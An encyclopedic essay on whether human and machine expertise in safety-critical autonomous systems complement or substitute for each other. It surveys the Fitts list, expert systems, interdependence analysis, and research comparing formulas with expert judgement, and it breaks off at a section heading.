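# Human and machine expertise in safety-critical autonomous systems: complements or substitutes

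## Human and machine expertise: the terms and the origin of the comparison

Human expertise is a person's reliably superior performance in a field, gained by training and experience. Machine expertise is comparable performance by a computer system that follows written rules or has learned from data. Both are now used in systems whose failure can kill, such as aircraft and driverless cars, and people have long disagreed about whether machine expertise complements human expertise or replaces it. On one view, the two are complementary. People forget, perform inconsistently and take years to train, but they can improvise and they know the world around the task. A machine's competence is lasting, consistent and easy to copy, but narrow. The rival view is that this contrast only describes the machines of a particular period, and that better ones will do the expert's whole job. The comparison goes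 back to a 1951 report on air traffic control and was developed more fully in the 1980s by the builders of "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

### Expertise in people

Few methods outside mathematics and logic are flawless. According to Buchanan in *Expert Systems*, a chapter on artificial intelligence for NASA's space station, specialists manage without flawless methods by building up specialised knowledge over extra years of training and experience, and by reasoning with it in situations they have learned to recognise. According to *Hybrid Reasoning Systems That Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence* (2025), experts also organise their knowledge differently from other people, around cues that lead them quickly to the next step.

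Buchanan held that experts must not only get good results but also be able to explain why a solution is plausible. On this view, someone who is repeatedly right but cannot explain why is merely lucky. Experts should also be able to reason about unfamiliar cases, where a novice with a good memory has only the textbook answer. Both requirements are open to doubt. Builders of expert systems found that specialists often could not put their own judgement into words, and *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that expert skill is typically narrow and often fails on novel cases even within the expert's own field. It is safer to define expertise by performance alone, and to treat how well experts can explain themselves or handle novel cases as an empirical question.

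### Safety-critical autonomous systems

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or seriously injure people, and autonomous to the extent that it selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A driverless car is the clearest example, since it steers and brakes around other drivers and pedestrians in unpredictable weather. An aircraft autopilot has a narrower task, such as holding an altitude, a heading or a planned path. A diagnostic system uses symptoms, test results or scans to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. It is a borderline case because a doctor usually makes the final decision, but an error that nobody catches can kill the patient.

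Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a safety-critical autonomous system go to people and which go to machines. The fallback is the person or system that takes over when the main controller cannot continue. When an airliner is on autopilot, the pilots are the fallback. In a car with nobody at the wheel, it might be a remote operator or a routine that stops the car.

### The Fitts list of 1951

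Research on function allocation began with an 84-page report on air navigation and traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. They were looking for a general answer to the problem of dividing responsibility between "men and machines". Their answer was a list of eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint and defend. In shortened form it runs:

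| People appeared to surpass machines in | Machines appeared to surpass people in |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals; applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
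| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list is a rule to automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people. Many engineers treated it as settled doctrine, although it compared people only with "present-day machines" and the accompanying text cautioned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". The text also noted that economics, training and the maintenance of skills might affect the decision to automate. Some later critics rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths.

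The caution about future machines was justified. The 1951 table listed long-term storage and recall as human strengths. A generation later, builders of expert systems counted permanent storage among the machine's main advantages.

### Rules taken from specialists

In *Application of Expert Systems in the Sciences*, Durkin defines an expert system as a program that captures a human expert's knowledge of a given problem and uses it to solve problems in a similar way. Durkin gave such a program two uses, which match the two sides of the debate over complements and substitutes. It can assist the expert, or it can act in the expert's place where expertise is lacking.

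People built such programs because experts were expensive or hard to find and computers would not get tired or bored, as Witteman and Krol recall in *Knowledge Based Systems*. Buchanan added that even where there is enough expertise, it is never close enough to the people who need it in a hurry. He also reported a survey of 86 users of tools for building expert systems. The benefits they perceived included replicating and preserving expertise, but also freeing human experts for more demanding problems.

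To build an expert system, a knowledge engineer interviews specialists and writes down what they know as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". The rules go into a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that applies them. The engine works by chaining rules, so from "if A then B", "if B then C" and the fact A, it derives C. Anyone can trace a conclusion back through the rules that produced it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that expert systems did not hallucinate, provided that the facts and rules were correct and the engine was sound.

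The best-known medical example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the mid-1970s to diagnose the cause of an infection and recommend drugs. According to Buchanan, its conclusions were as good as those of infectious-disease specialists at Stanford Medical Center. But Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) pointed out in *Expert Systems*, a review of several working projects, that MYCIN's rules linked symptoms to diseases without any model of the body, of how a disease causes symptoms or of how a treatment cures it. A program built this way can match a specialist on the cases its rules cover, but it has no basis for reasoning about other cases.

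Some machines of the period performed at a high level without any explicit representation of knowledge, and Bobrow and colleagues give the autopilot as an example. They add that "expert" implies narrow specialisation as well as competence, and they think expert systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus.

Their main success was R1, later XCON, which checked customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers and worked out how the parts of each machine should fit together. The prototype of early 1980 had about 750 rules. The mature system had about 3,500, after more than 50 person-years of work, and it configured over 97 percent of the orders for one family of machines, in a more consistent style than the company's technical editors. XCON was not safety-critical, but its record bears on the claim that machine expertise is permanent. The rules did not fade, but the products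 they described kept changing. About 35 percent of the added rules dealt with new types of computer, and maintenance stayed expensive.

The "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" held the approach back. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, specialists often could not articulate the tacit knowledge behind their judgements, and turning what they could articulate into formal rules took long and costly collaboration. The commercial boom did not last either. Looking back in 2000, Gaines reprinted in *Knowledge Science and Technology* a 1985 projection that revenue from expert systems would grow about elevenfold by 1990. The projected market for artificial intelligence does not seem to have materialised, and most of the companies on one list of suppliers had disappeared. Gaines did not regard this as simple failure, because much of the technology had passed into ordinary business software,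 where people no longer thought of it as artificial intelligence.

### Waterman's comparison

The fuller comparison of human and machine expertise is associated with Donald Waterman, whose textbook *A Guide to Expert Systems* appeared in 1986. In brief paraphrase, the comparison is that human expertise fades, is hard to pass on and is unpredictable, whereas machine expertise lasts, is easy to copy and gives consistent answers. However, human expertise is also adaptable and broad and includes common sense, while machine expertise is narrow.

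Other writers of the expert-system era made the same points, though often only those that favoured the machine. *An expert system for recommending suitable ornamental fish addition to an aquarium* (2014) reproduces a table, published by Durkin in 1994, that describes the human expert as perishable, variable, costly and available in one place during the working day, and the expert system as lasting, consistent, affordable and available anywhere at any time. All seven rows favour the program, and none covers improvisation or common sense. *Use of artificial intelligence in analytical systems for the clinical laboratory* includes the limits as well. It says that expert systems preserve expertise and make it widely available at lower cost, but that they are unsuitable for problems that need creative invention and of doubtful use for those that need broad common-sense knowledge.

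Such tables are weak evidence. Their entries are one-word judgements, mostly by people who built or promoted the systems, and they compare an idealised program with an average employee. The case histories partly support them. XCON was more consistent than the editors, but Buchanan was already describing MYCIN's medical knowledge as dated.

### Learning from data

The second way for a machine to acquire expertise avoids interviewing an expert. Michie's *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* describes an early version, "computer induction", in which a program works out rules from a set of an expert's example decisions. Experts can supply such decisions even when they cannot state a rule.

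In present-day machine learning, developers assemble a large body of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples well. Nobody writes the rules, and usually nobody can read them from the model afterwards. Machine learning appealed to medicine partly because hand-written rules needed so much upkeep. *Medical AI across Data Regimes to Promote Proactive Health* describes such rule sets as transparent to clinicians but costly to build and burdensome to maintain, since new clinical evidence required extensive work by experts and old rules became inconsistent or outdated.

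Systems that learn from data face the problem of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it now meets. A system may perform badly on the new cases without any sign that it is doing so. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) saw this as a return of an old problem. It argued that data-trained systems were as brittle as the expert systems of the 1980s, and that driverless cars had no common sense to fall back on when their expertise reached its limits.

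That assessment was of the machines of 2021, and its claim that they are narrow has become outdated faster than the rest. In *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, Harel and Marron (2023) informally listed the differences that ordinary people might name. They still credited humans with sensitivity to context and common sense, but they credited machines with breadth. A person who handles technical problems with a health provider's website is not expected to discuss medicine as well, while a machine generally has no such limit. *Is AI a functional equivalent to expertise in organizations and decision-making?* likewise treats restriction to one domain as a feature of earlier systems, and it identifies the remaining human advantage as the ability to fit general principles to a particular situation.

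### The contrasts behind the adjectives

The words in Waterman's comparison combine properties that can occur separately. Perishability, for example, is the loss of competence over time. People lose competence by forgetting, while machines lose it when the world changes, as with MYCIN's medical knowledge. A stored program can therefore perish in this sense even if it stays identical for decades.

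An expert can be both consistent and unpredictable, because repeatability and predictability are different properties. Repeatability means giving the same answer to the same case on different occasions. Predictability is how well an observer can tell in advance what an expert will do and when it will fail. A program may give the same wrong answer to the same scan a thousand times, which makes it perfectly repeatable, while its users have no idea which scan it will get wrong next. A surgeon whose work varies a little from day to day may be easier to predict.

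Adaptivity is the ability to form a new, workable procedure when the known ones no longer fit. World context is knowledge beyond the task itself, including common sense and facts about the present situation. People often need both. A driver who meets a flooded road needs world context to guess that the water is deep and adaptivity to find another way through. But someone can know a lot about a situation without being able to work out what to do.

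Transferability can mean how easily expertise passes to another holder (copying) or how well it works in a new setting (generalising). Machines clearly lead in copying, since duplicating a program takes minutes and training a specialist takes years. It is less clear whether they lead in generalising. *Emergence is Overrated* describes surgical skill as remarkably task-specific, and cites an experiment in which Sternberg and Frensch changed the rules of bridge and found that more expert players had more difficulty adapting.

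### Complements and substitutes

Two resources are complements if having one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if having one lowers it. A chopping board makes a knife more useful, while a food processor makes it less useful, even though the food processor and the knife are very different tools. Human and machine expertise can likewise have different strengths and still be substitutes. Whether they are complements depends on whether the work still needs the person's expertise after the machine has done its part.

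Gaines quotes a case in which the relation varied within a single job. At a fermentation plant of the drug company Eli Lilly, an expert system came to reach the same conclusions as a specialist named Phil from the same data. It took over that part of his job, which freed 40 hours of his time a month. When it detected a problem or its conclusion was uncertain, it paged Phil or an assistant. The system was a substitute for Phil in routine checking but closer to a complement in difficult cases, because he now had more time for them and was also the fallback. He took early retirement in 1993, as did many of the plant's other experienced staff.

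Whether employers replace their experts with machines is a separate question from whether they should, because a machine can displace an expert without being as good. *Why Gen AI can't fully replace us for now*, an essay from the Washington research institute Brookings, warns of a "Turing trap" in which a cheap automated substitute of lower quality displaces expensive human work, and people then lose the practice that builds hard-to-document know-how.

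Complementary team performance means that a human and a machine together achieve a better result than either does alone. This is a stricter standard than improving on the human's performance. A doctor may diagnose better with a system's help than without it, but the pair may still do worse than the system by itself because the doctor overrules it in the wrong cases. The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A doctor who approves every output adds nothing to the system's accuracy, even if the doctor has knowledge that the system lacks.

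## The case that the two are complementary

People who think human and machine expertise are complementary disagree about how to design systems that combine them. Some would assign each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Others think this misunderstands both people and machines. They would start from how the two depend on each other during the work, and would often have both contribute to the same task.

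### Dividing the work by strength

Mary Cummings, then an engineer at Duke University, set out a detailed scheme in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) for dividing work between people and machines according to their strengths. She had spent more than a decade teaching engineers and computer scientists, most of whom wanted to automate as much as possible. She reported that many control engineers saw the person as a mere disturbance that good design should remove.

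Besides the Fitts list of 1951, these engineers had a ten-step scale of "levels of automation". At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time, and at level 10 it ignores the person. The scale describes who has authority over a decision but gives no reason to choose one level over another. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings complained that literal-minded students who heard of a level five would design to level five, although a single mission usually needs different levels for different functions.

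Cummings's own scheme places tasks on two scales. The first is the kind of behaviour a task requires, rising from skill through rule and knowledge to expertise. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described the first three in 1983, and Cummings added expertise. The second scale is uncertainty, which is high when nobody can determine the situation precisely, usually because information is missing or degraded. Uncertainty can come from the environment, such as birds near an airport, or from inside the system, such as a failing sensor or a tired operator. The higher a task is on these scales, the more of it Cummings would leave to people.

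Skill-based behaviour is practised, nearly automatic movement that corrects an error. To keep an aircraft in stable flight, a pilot compares its heading, altitude and airspeed with the intended ones and moves the controls to correct any difference. Student pilots spend most of their training learning to do this. An autopilot does the same task better with sensors and a computer, because people struggle to sustain close attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes and need about half a second to turn a signal into a movement. Driverless mining trucks also follow their paths so exactly that engineers have to program in some variation. Otherwise, the trucks wear ruts that make the road difficult for human drivers.

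A machine's superiority at simple tasks depends on its sensors. Gyroscopes, accelerometers and satellite navigation measure an aircraft's motion very precisely. Surgical robots had no sensors as dependable in 2014, so surgeons controlled even the most advanced ones remotely. Cars could already park themselves, but a traffic officer's gestures were too difficult for computer vision to interpret. When the machine's sensors are poor, a person therefore has to do more of even a simple task.

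Rule-based behaviour means following a stored procedure. When an engine warning light comes on, pilots look up the right procedure in a manual and carry out its steps, since there are too many procedures to memorise. A computer will carry out the steps more consistently than any person. Choosing the procedure is harder, because one alarm can indicate several faults and a serious failure often affects several systems at once. Where the rules are well established and the sensors are reliable, as in much of a nuclear power station, the computer can also choose the procedure.

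A route-planning algorithm takes account only of the variables its designers thought of and could quantify, so it may send a vehicle down a road that an accident has just blocked. Cummings proposes that the person and the computer plan together, with the computer searching the options and the person correcting for what the calculation leaves out. She adds that when time is short, a route that is good enough and still works if conditions change may be better than an optimal one based on wrong assumptions.

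At the level of knowledge, no stored procedure settles what to do, and the person reasons from a mental model of how the system and its surroundings behave. Cummings's example is US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320 that lost thrust in both engines over New York in January 2009 after hitting a flock of geese. The captain had to choose between trying to reach a nearby airport and ditching in the Hudson River. He quickly thought through the consequences of each option and chose the river, and everyone on board survived. By Cummings's account, the flight-control system meanwhile trimmed the aircraft, computed the ideal gliding speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find hard to maintain by hand. She regards this mutual support as critical to the outcome.

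The case fits her argument because one emergency contained both a decision for a person and a control task for a machine. But it is a single successful flight, and it cannot show how a different division of labour would have turned out. Part of the captain's decision could also have been calculated, since an aircraft's height, speed and gliding performance roughly determine which runways it can reach. Designers would have found it hard to program a system in advance to treat a river as a runway.

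Cummings describes expertise as coming from the use of knowledge under varied and uncertain conditions. Of two pilots with the same number of hours, the one who has dealt with many system failures has more expertise than the one who has had none. Such experts can judge a situation quickly without comparing every possible plan. Her definition is narrower than reliably superior performance, because a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours may be excellent on ordinary flights. Cummings thought that computers of the time could not achieve this kind of expertise but could help by filtering and organising data.

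A task can also change level while someone is doing it. In 2009, ice affected the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, giving the pilots false readings. The autopilot had been keeping the flight stable, but doing so now required someone to work out which instruments to believe. According to Cummings, the pilots lacked the knowledge and experience to do this. The aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board. The scheme correctly assigns the task to people at that point, but this is of little use if they cannot do it.

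At the 2018 workshop, Cummings added limited experimental evidence. In a small experiment on flying an army drone, having a person supervise a computer worked better in normal conditions than having the person fly by hand. In a simulated accident, supervision could slow things down, but the results were no worse than with manual control. She also described how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a vision system classify it as a speed-limit sign, and took this as a reason to keep people involved wherever uncertainty was likely.

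Many of Cummings's examples of what computers could not do reflected the limits of sensors and software in the 2010s. Her scheme can hold without them, because it implies that a task passes to the machine once the sensors are reliable and the uncertainty is low. She expected automation to keep pushing people up the scale. This kind of complementarity is conditional, because an autopilot makes a pilot's judgement more valuable only while the pilot still has some to exercise, and the scheme does not guarantee that the pilot always will.

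### Jordan's objection to comparison

Nehemiah Jordan had seen this weakness in a 1963 article in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. He accepted the facts in the existing versions of the Fitts list but objected to the comparison itself. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe both in the same terms, such as speed, accuracy and capacity. Once someone has described a human function exactly in those terms, an engineer can in principle build a machine to perform it, usually better than a person does. In a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, Jordan concluded that insofar as a person is comparable to a machine, "we do not really need him any more".

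Fitts reached almost the same point in 1962 but drew a different lesson. He thought that if engineers could not build a machine to match a person at some function, this only showed how little psychologists understood about how people perform it, and that research might close this gap. Jordan thought comparing people with machines was misguided from the start.

Jordan and Fitts both assumed that engineers need an exact description of a task before they can build a machine to do it. Machine learning weakens that assumption, because a system can learn from examples to do something that nobody can put into words. Jordan's argument therefore cannot show that people will always be needed, but it does show that a list of the relative strengths of people and machines is an unstable basis for that claim.

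Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary rather than comparable. He wrote that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but have no flexibility. De Winter and Dodou point out that this is a reduced form of the Fitts list, and they are right that Jordan was still comparing. But a designer who follows Jordan asks what each party can supply that the other lacks, whereas one who follows the Fitts list asks which party should perform a task.

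*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises a tradition, which it traces to Fitts, of measuring workers against machines and then using training, design and automation to make them perform more reliably, as machines do. If people are valuable because they are flexible, this approach may remove the quality that complements the machine.

### The Un-Fitts list

Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, turned Jordan's idea into a table that became known as the "Un-Fitts list". It matches each limit of machines with something people do to make up for it, and each human ability with a reason why people build machines anyway. In paraphrase:

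| Limits of machines | What machines need people to do | Abilities of people | Why people still build machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are not very sensitive to context, and only within a fixed set of categories | Keep them aligned with the context | Knowledge and attention make them sensitive to context | To stay informed about events |
| They detect little change, and recognise anomalies only within those categories | Keep them stable while the world varies | They notice anomalies, and so notice change | To check and correct perceptions that reach them indirectly |
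| They adapt little, and only within those categories | Repair the categories | They adapt in pursuit of their goals | To bring about useful change when the situation has changed |
| They have no awareness that their model of the world is itself part of the world | Keep the model aligned with the world | They are aware of this | To put their own models into computable form |

The last row is the most abstract. A driverless car's map is a model of the streets, but it is also an object in the world that someone has to maintain. If a road crew moves a lane overnight, the car may follow its map perfectly and still be in the wrong place. A person who understands that maps go out of date can suspect that the map is wrong, which a program can't do if it treats the map as the street itself.

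The Un-Fitts list improves on the Fitts list because it describes how people and machines depend on each other. It also explains why a capable person would want a machine, since people in a control room or cockpit see most of the world through instruments. But it is no better supported by measurements than the Fitts list, and it is generous to people, because the sensitivity to context it credits them with depends on attention, which often fails. Its description of machines fits programs with hand-written categories better than it fits models that have learned from many examples.

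### The substitution myth

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected to the lists for another reason. MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the Fitts list. A designer who moves a task from the human column to the machine column easily assumes that the rest of the person's work will stay the same. Sarter and colleagues called this assumption the substitution myth in 1997. Dekker and Woods argued that it is false because automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

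When an autopilot takes over holding an altitude, it also creates new work for the pilot, who has to select the right mode, enter the target, check that the autopilot has accepted it and notice if it disengages. Something similar probably happened at the Eli Lilly plant that Gaines described. Once the expert system did the routine checking, the specialist presumably came to the difficult cases without having followed the data that preceded them.

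Human strengths are therefore not fixed. Automation changes people's work and eventually their abilities, so a list of their strengths drawn up beforehand may no longer describe them. Lisanne Bainbridge described the best-known of these changes in 1983 as the "ironies of automation". *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies the argument to the use of AI in design work.

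Dekker and Woods concluded that designers should stop asking who does what and ask how to make people and automation "get along together". Dropping the first question goes too far, because the designer of a vehicle must still decide whether a computer or a person operates the brakes. It is more defensible to conclude that every decision about who does what also redesigns the person's job, and can do so in unexpected ways, so designers have to study the new job before they can judge that decision.

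### Interdependence analysis

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues took a step towards a design method for getting people and machines to work well together. They wanted robots that work less like tools and more like teammates. Earlier approaches, such as function allocation, supervisory control and adjustable autonomy, were mostly ways to find the right degree of machine independence, whether fixed or changing with the circumstances. Matthew Johnson's group started from interdependence, the ways in which one party's work depends on what the other does.

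This work led to a method called interdependence analysis. Designers break a joint activity into tasks, and each task into the capacities it requires, such as detecting an obstacle, recognising what it is and choosing a way around it. For each capacity, they rate whether the party performing it can do so alone and reliably, alone but not always reliably, only with help, or not at all. They also rate whether the other party's help would be impossible, useful for speed, useful for reliability, or indispensable. They repeat this for different arrangements, for instance with the robot performing and the person helping, then with the roles reversed.

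Interdependence analysis differs most clearly from ordinary function allocation when a machine can do a task alone but sometimes fails. A designer who divides the work by strength may compare success rates and give the task to the machine. With interdependence analysis, the designer treats the occasional failures as a reason to look for help. Suppose a robot grips door handles correctly 49 times out of 50, while a remote operator working the arm by hand succeeds only 40 times. If the operator can recognise a bad grip from a camera image and nudge the robot's hand before it closes, the two together may still do better than the robot alone.

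For every point where help is possible, the designers then work out what each party needs in order to observe the relevant parts of the other's state, predict what it will do next, and direct or influence it. In the door example, the robot has to display its intended grip early enough for the operator to respond, and the operator needs a control for small corrections. Without these, the operator cannot apply their useful knowledge.

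Systems that learn from data are difficult to fit into this scheme because they are opaque, and a display of what such a system will do next may not show why. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that people in medicine and war should initially treat these systems somewhat as handlers treat working dogs. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning, but can learn through training and experience when to rely on the dog, and remains responsible for how it is used. Wood suggests that people should eventually regard these systems as collaborators.

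Wood also distinguishes several kinds of trust, drawing on work by the psychologists Malle and Ullman. A weapon-guidance system may be capable and reliable at hitting vehicles but take no account of nearby civilians, so trusting its aim is no reason to trust it to avoid harming them. The comparison with dogs is helpful here because it makes knowledge of the particular system part of the human's expertise. The comparison is weaker when software is updated, because an update can change a machine's behaviour at once and leave the handler's experience out of date, while a dog's behaviour rarely changes overnight.

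### The defence of the Fitts list

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory, meant to explain and predict which functions designers automate, instead of a design procedure. They argue that it meets six criteria for judging theories, taken from cognitive science: its assumptions are plausible, its explanation agrees with what is known, people can understand it, it is simple, it describes existing data, and it applies to new cases.

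De Winter and Dodou's central claim is that the list captures the main regularity of automation. Designers automate a function if a machine performs it better than a person, and otherwise they have little reason to. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly collect data and handle automatic control, while people diagnose, plan and decide. The list omits fatigue, job satisfaction, cost, organisational setting and the possibility of passing a task back and forth between person and machine. But every theory omits something, and de Winter and Dodou think that the more detailed rivals are more precise but apply more narrowly. One of these is a model that calculates how long to delay messages to a driver, based on the driver's age, the car's speed and the road's curvature. Its answers are exact but may not hold outside the laboratory.

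Critics object that theories of complementarity do not say explicitly whether to automate a given function, and that it is hard to specify a result that would refute the theories. But they have given Fitts's 1951 report too little credit. It warned that pilots might lose skills they rarely used and that people might be unable to take over when a machine broke down. Fitts himself called the report's list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

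The defence works best against the charge that the list is too simple. It works less well against Dekker and Woods, who were criticising a way of designing systems. A theory could accurately describe what designers usually do even if that practice is a mistake. The agreement between the list and existing systems is also weaker evidence than it looks, because designers who consult the list will tend to produce designs that agree with it. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review that found the list and its variants to be the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

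Their reply to Jordan's paradox has a similar problem. They say the list avoids the paradox by crediting people with abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. Yet they acknowledge that machine learning has since brought inductive reasoning to computers, and that some of the eleven statements may no longer hold. That leaves the general rule to automate whatever the machine does better, which does not determine whether people will keep any part of the work.

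The complaint about testability is fair for much of the writing on teamwork, but less fair for interdependence analysis, which predicts where help should improve a result. Researchers can also test the logic of Fitts' list on particular tasks. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), for example, reports an experiment on how a person and a robot should divide control over position and force in a shared physical task.

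### One delivery vehicle, two designs

Suppose a company wants to run small driverless delivery vans in a city, with remote supervisors watching by video link. Two designers could use the same vans, sensors and supervisors and still build different systems if one gave each task to whichever does it better, the human or the machine, and the other designed around how the two depend on each other.

| Task | Division by strength | Design for interdependence |
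|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane and braking | The van does it alone while its sensors work well | The van does it, and keeps emergency braking active when a supervisor is steering |
| Planning the route | The van calculates a route, and a supervisor replaces it if it fails | Supervisors add news of floods or events in advance, and the van marks where its map and its sensors disagree |
| Dealing with an unfamiliar obstacle | The van stops and hands control to a supervisor | The van shows what it has detected and its intended path, and the supervisor can correct either |
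| Managing an emergency, such as an injured pedestrian | An experienced supervisor takes charge | An experienced supervisor takes charge while the van reports on people and vehicles outside the camera view |

Suppose a water main bursts at a junction and a police officer waves traffic across the pavement to get around the hole. The software in the first designer's van detects that it cannot interpret the scene with enough confidence, so the van stops, calls a supervisor and waits. The supervisor, who was looking at another van a moment ago, now has to understand the junction, work out what the officer wants and drive the van across the pavement remotely.

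The second designer's van would alert a supervisor when it first detected a person standing in the road ahead. The supervisor would see the van's planned path, realise that the person was a police officer and draw a new path across the pavement. The van would then follow the path at walking speed and stop for any pedestrian. The supervisor interprets the officer's gesture and permits the van to break an ordinary traffic rule, while the van controls its own movement quickly and continuously. Driving researchers call a complete handover traded control and a joint operation shared control. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate the two in relation to the pitfalls of automation.

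Shared work takes more of the supervisor's time. If each van needs two minutes of attention an hour, one supervisor can cover at most 30 vans, and fewer in practice because calls will coincide. If earlier alerts raise the figure to six minutes, the limit falls to ten. With these illustrative numbers, the second design must prevent enough accidents and blocked roads to justify three times as many supervisors. It is also harder to build, because the van must display its plans clearly and accept partial instructions, and engineers have to test many more combinations of human and machine action.

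The company could compare the designs by running both through the same simulated events and counting collisions, unnecessary stops and minutes of supervision. The division by strength is likely to do well on routes where strange events are rare and a stationary van is harmless. The design for interdependence is more useful where such events are common, or where stopping is dangerous, as on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance. Under either design, the van must also be able to reach a safe place to stop by itself, because no supervisor can help if the video link fails while the officer is waving.

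## The case that machines can replace the human expert

Both designs for the delivery van keep a human supervisor, but advocates of replacement see that role as temporary. They argue that simple formulas already match or beat experts at turning information into a judgement, and that machines keep acquiring abilities that once seemed unique to people. They also argue that once a machine is better on nearly every case, a person who intervenes causes more errors than they prevent, and that driverless cars already have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. If these claims hold and machines keep improving, machines should eventually take over the expert's whole job, including serving as the fallback.

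The claims come from separate fields, and several of the researchers behind them do not conclude that machines can replace the human expert. But the argument can hold even if people remain better at some things, as long as those advantages are too rare, or too hard to use in time, to justify keeping a person in the system.

### Formulas against experts

The oldest evidence concerns forecasts about people. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting outcomes such as whether a parolee would offend again or how a student would do at college. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head, while statistical prediction combines it using a formula or table based on past cases. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, and in all but one the statistical method was about as accurate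 as the expert or more accurate.

The formulas did not have to be sophisticated. A statistician would normally choose the weights w in a formula such as

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

so that it fits past cases as closely as possible. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that this step mattered surprisingly little. One can put every measure on a common scale, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and then add the measures up with equal weights. Even formulas like this tended to predict better than experts. When the measures mostly agree with one another, changing the weights hardly changes which cases come out on top, while an expert who weighs the same evidence differently from one day to the next adds error. Dawes's method still left people an important job, because somebody had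 to know which measures mattered and whether a high score was a good or a bad sign.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement in predicting health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. On the count most favourable to formulas, they were clearly better in nearly half of the studies, experts were clearly better in eight, and the rest were close to ties. Other ways of counting put the experts clearly ahead in up to 16 percent of studies. The formulas kept their advantage over both experienced and inexperienced judges. A tie is enough for the replacement argument, since a formula costs almost nothing to use.

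Formulas have a weaker record in medical diagnosis. According to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), prediction rules were rarely better than doctors' judgement. There was usually a trade-off between missing fewer cases of a disease and clearing more patients of it, and no rule did better than the doctors on both in any comparison. The studies tested the rules on their own, so doctors who use a rule to support their judgement may get different results.

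All this evidence comes from cases where a person had already collected the facts and put them into a form that a formula could use. Meehl also accepted that an expert should overrule a formula if they learn a rare, decisive fact, such as that someone has just broken a leg. A driver's hardest task is often noticing the relevant fact. The success of formulas is therefore weak evidence about driving unless machines can both perceive and calculate.

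### The human entries that have moved

De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked whether people still believed the list six decades later. In an electronic vote, 249 engineering master's students judged whether humans or machines were better on each of the list's eleven statements. Another 2,948 respondents from 103 countries did the same through a crowdsourcing service. The respondents favoured machines in detecting signals, perceiving patterns and remembering things for a long time, all of which the 1951 report had credited to people.

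De Winter and Hancock list reversals for three of the six human entries, but not for improvising, inductive reasoning or judgement, on which the complementary view relies most. The survey also measured opinion and did not test machines against people. De Winter and Hancock add that the 1951 report had already anticipated some of the changes.

A defender of replacement expects machines to overtake humans on the other three entries too, and machine learning has already cast doubt on the human advantage in inductive reasoning. Machines have indeed been overtaking humans, but they did so first on the entries that were easiest to measure. An engineer can test whether a sensor detects fainter light than the eye does, but it is much less clear how to test whether a machine has better judgement than a pilot.

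Ten years after the survey, de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, argued that the science of fitting work to people is in decline because it lags behind AI. They want their colleagues to analyse large amounts of data with AI models and rely less on diagrams of whole work systems and on loosely defined concepts such as workload. To demonstrate this, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview rate nine instrument dials from a 1949 study on eight statements, and repeated this 475 times. The ratings correlated strongly with how often the study's 176 participants had misread each dial and how long they had taken to read it.

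Here a model predicted how well people would read an instrument, which is part of an ergonomics expert's work. But the correlation rests on only nine dials, and because the 1949 study is a classic, the model may have learned its results in training. De Winter and Eisma describe AI as an aid that enriches people's thinking and do not claim that machines will replace experts, though they warn that researchers who do not learn to use it risk becoming irrelevant.

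A machine can also make an expert's skill unnecessary without reproducing it. In *The expert and the machine*, Meyer (2015) gives the example of digital cameras, which let people with almost no technical skill take sharp photographs. Meyer concludes that people and machines converge, because such tools also encourage new kinds of creative expertise. But the example supports the replacement argument, since it means a machine only has to match the results of expert work. A driverless car doesn't need to watch the road as a person does if its sensors cover every direction at once.

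### When human help adds error

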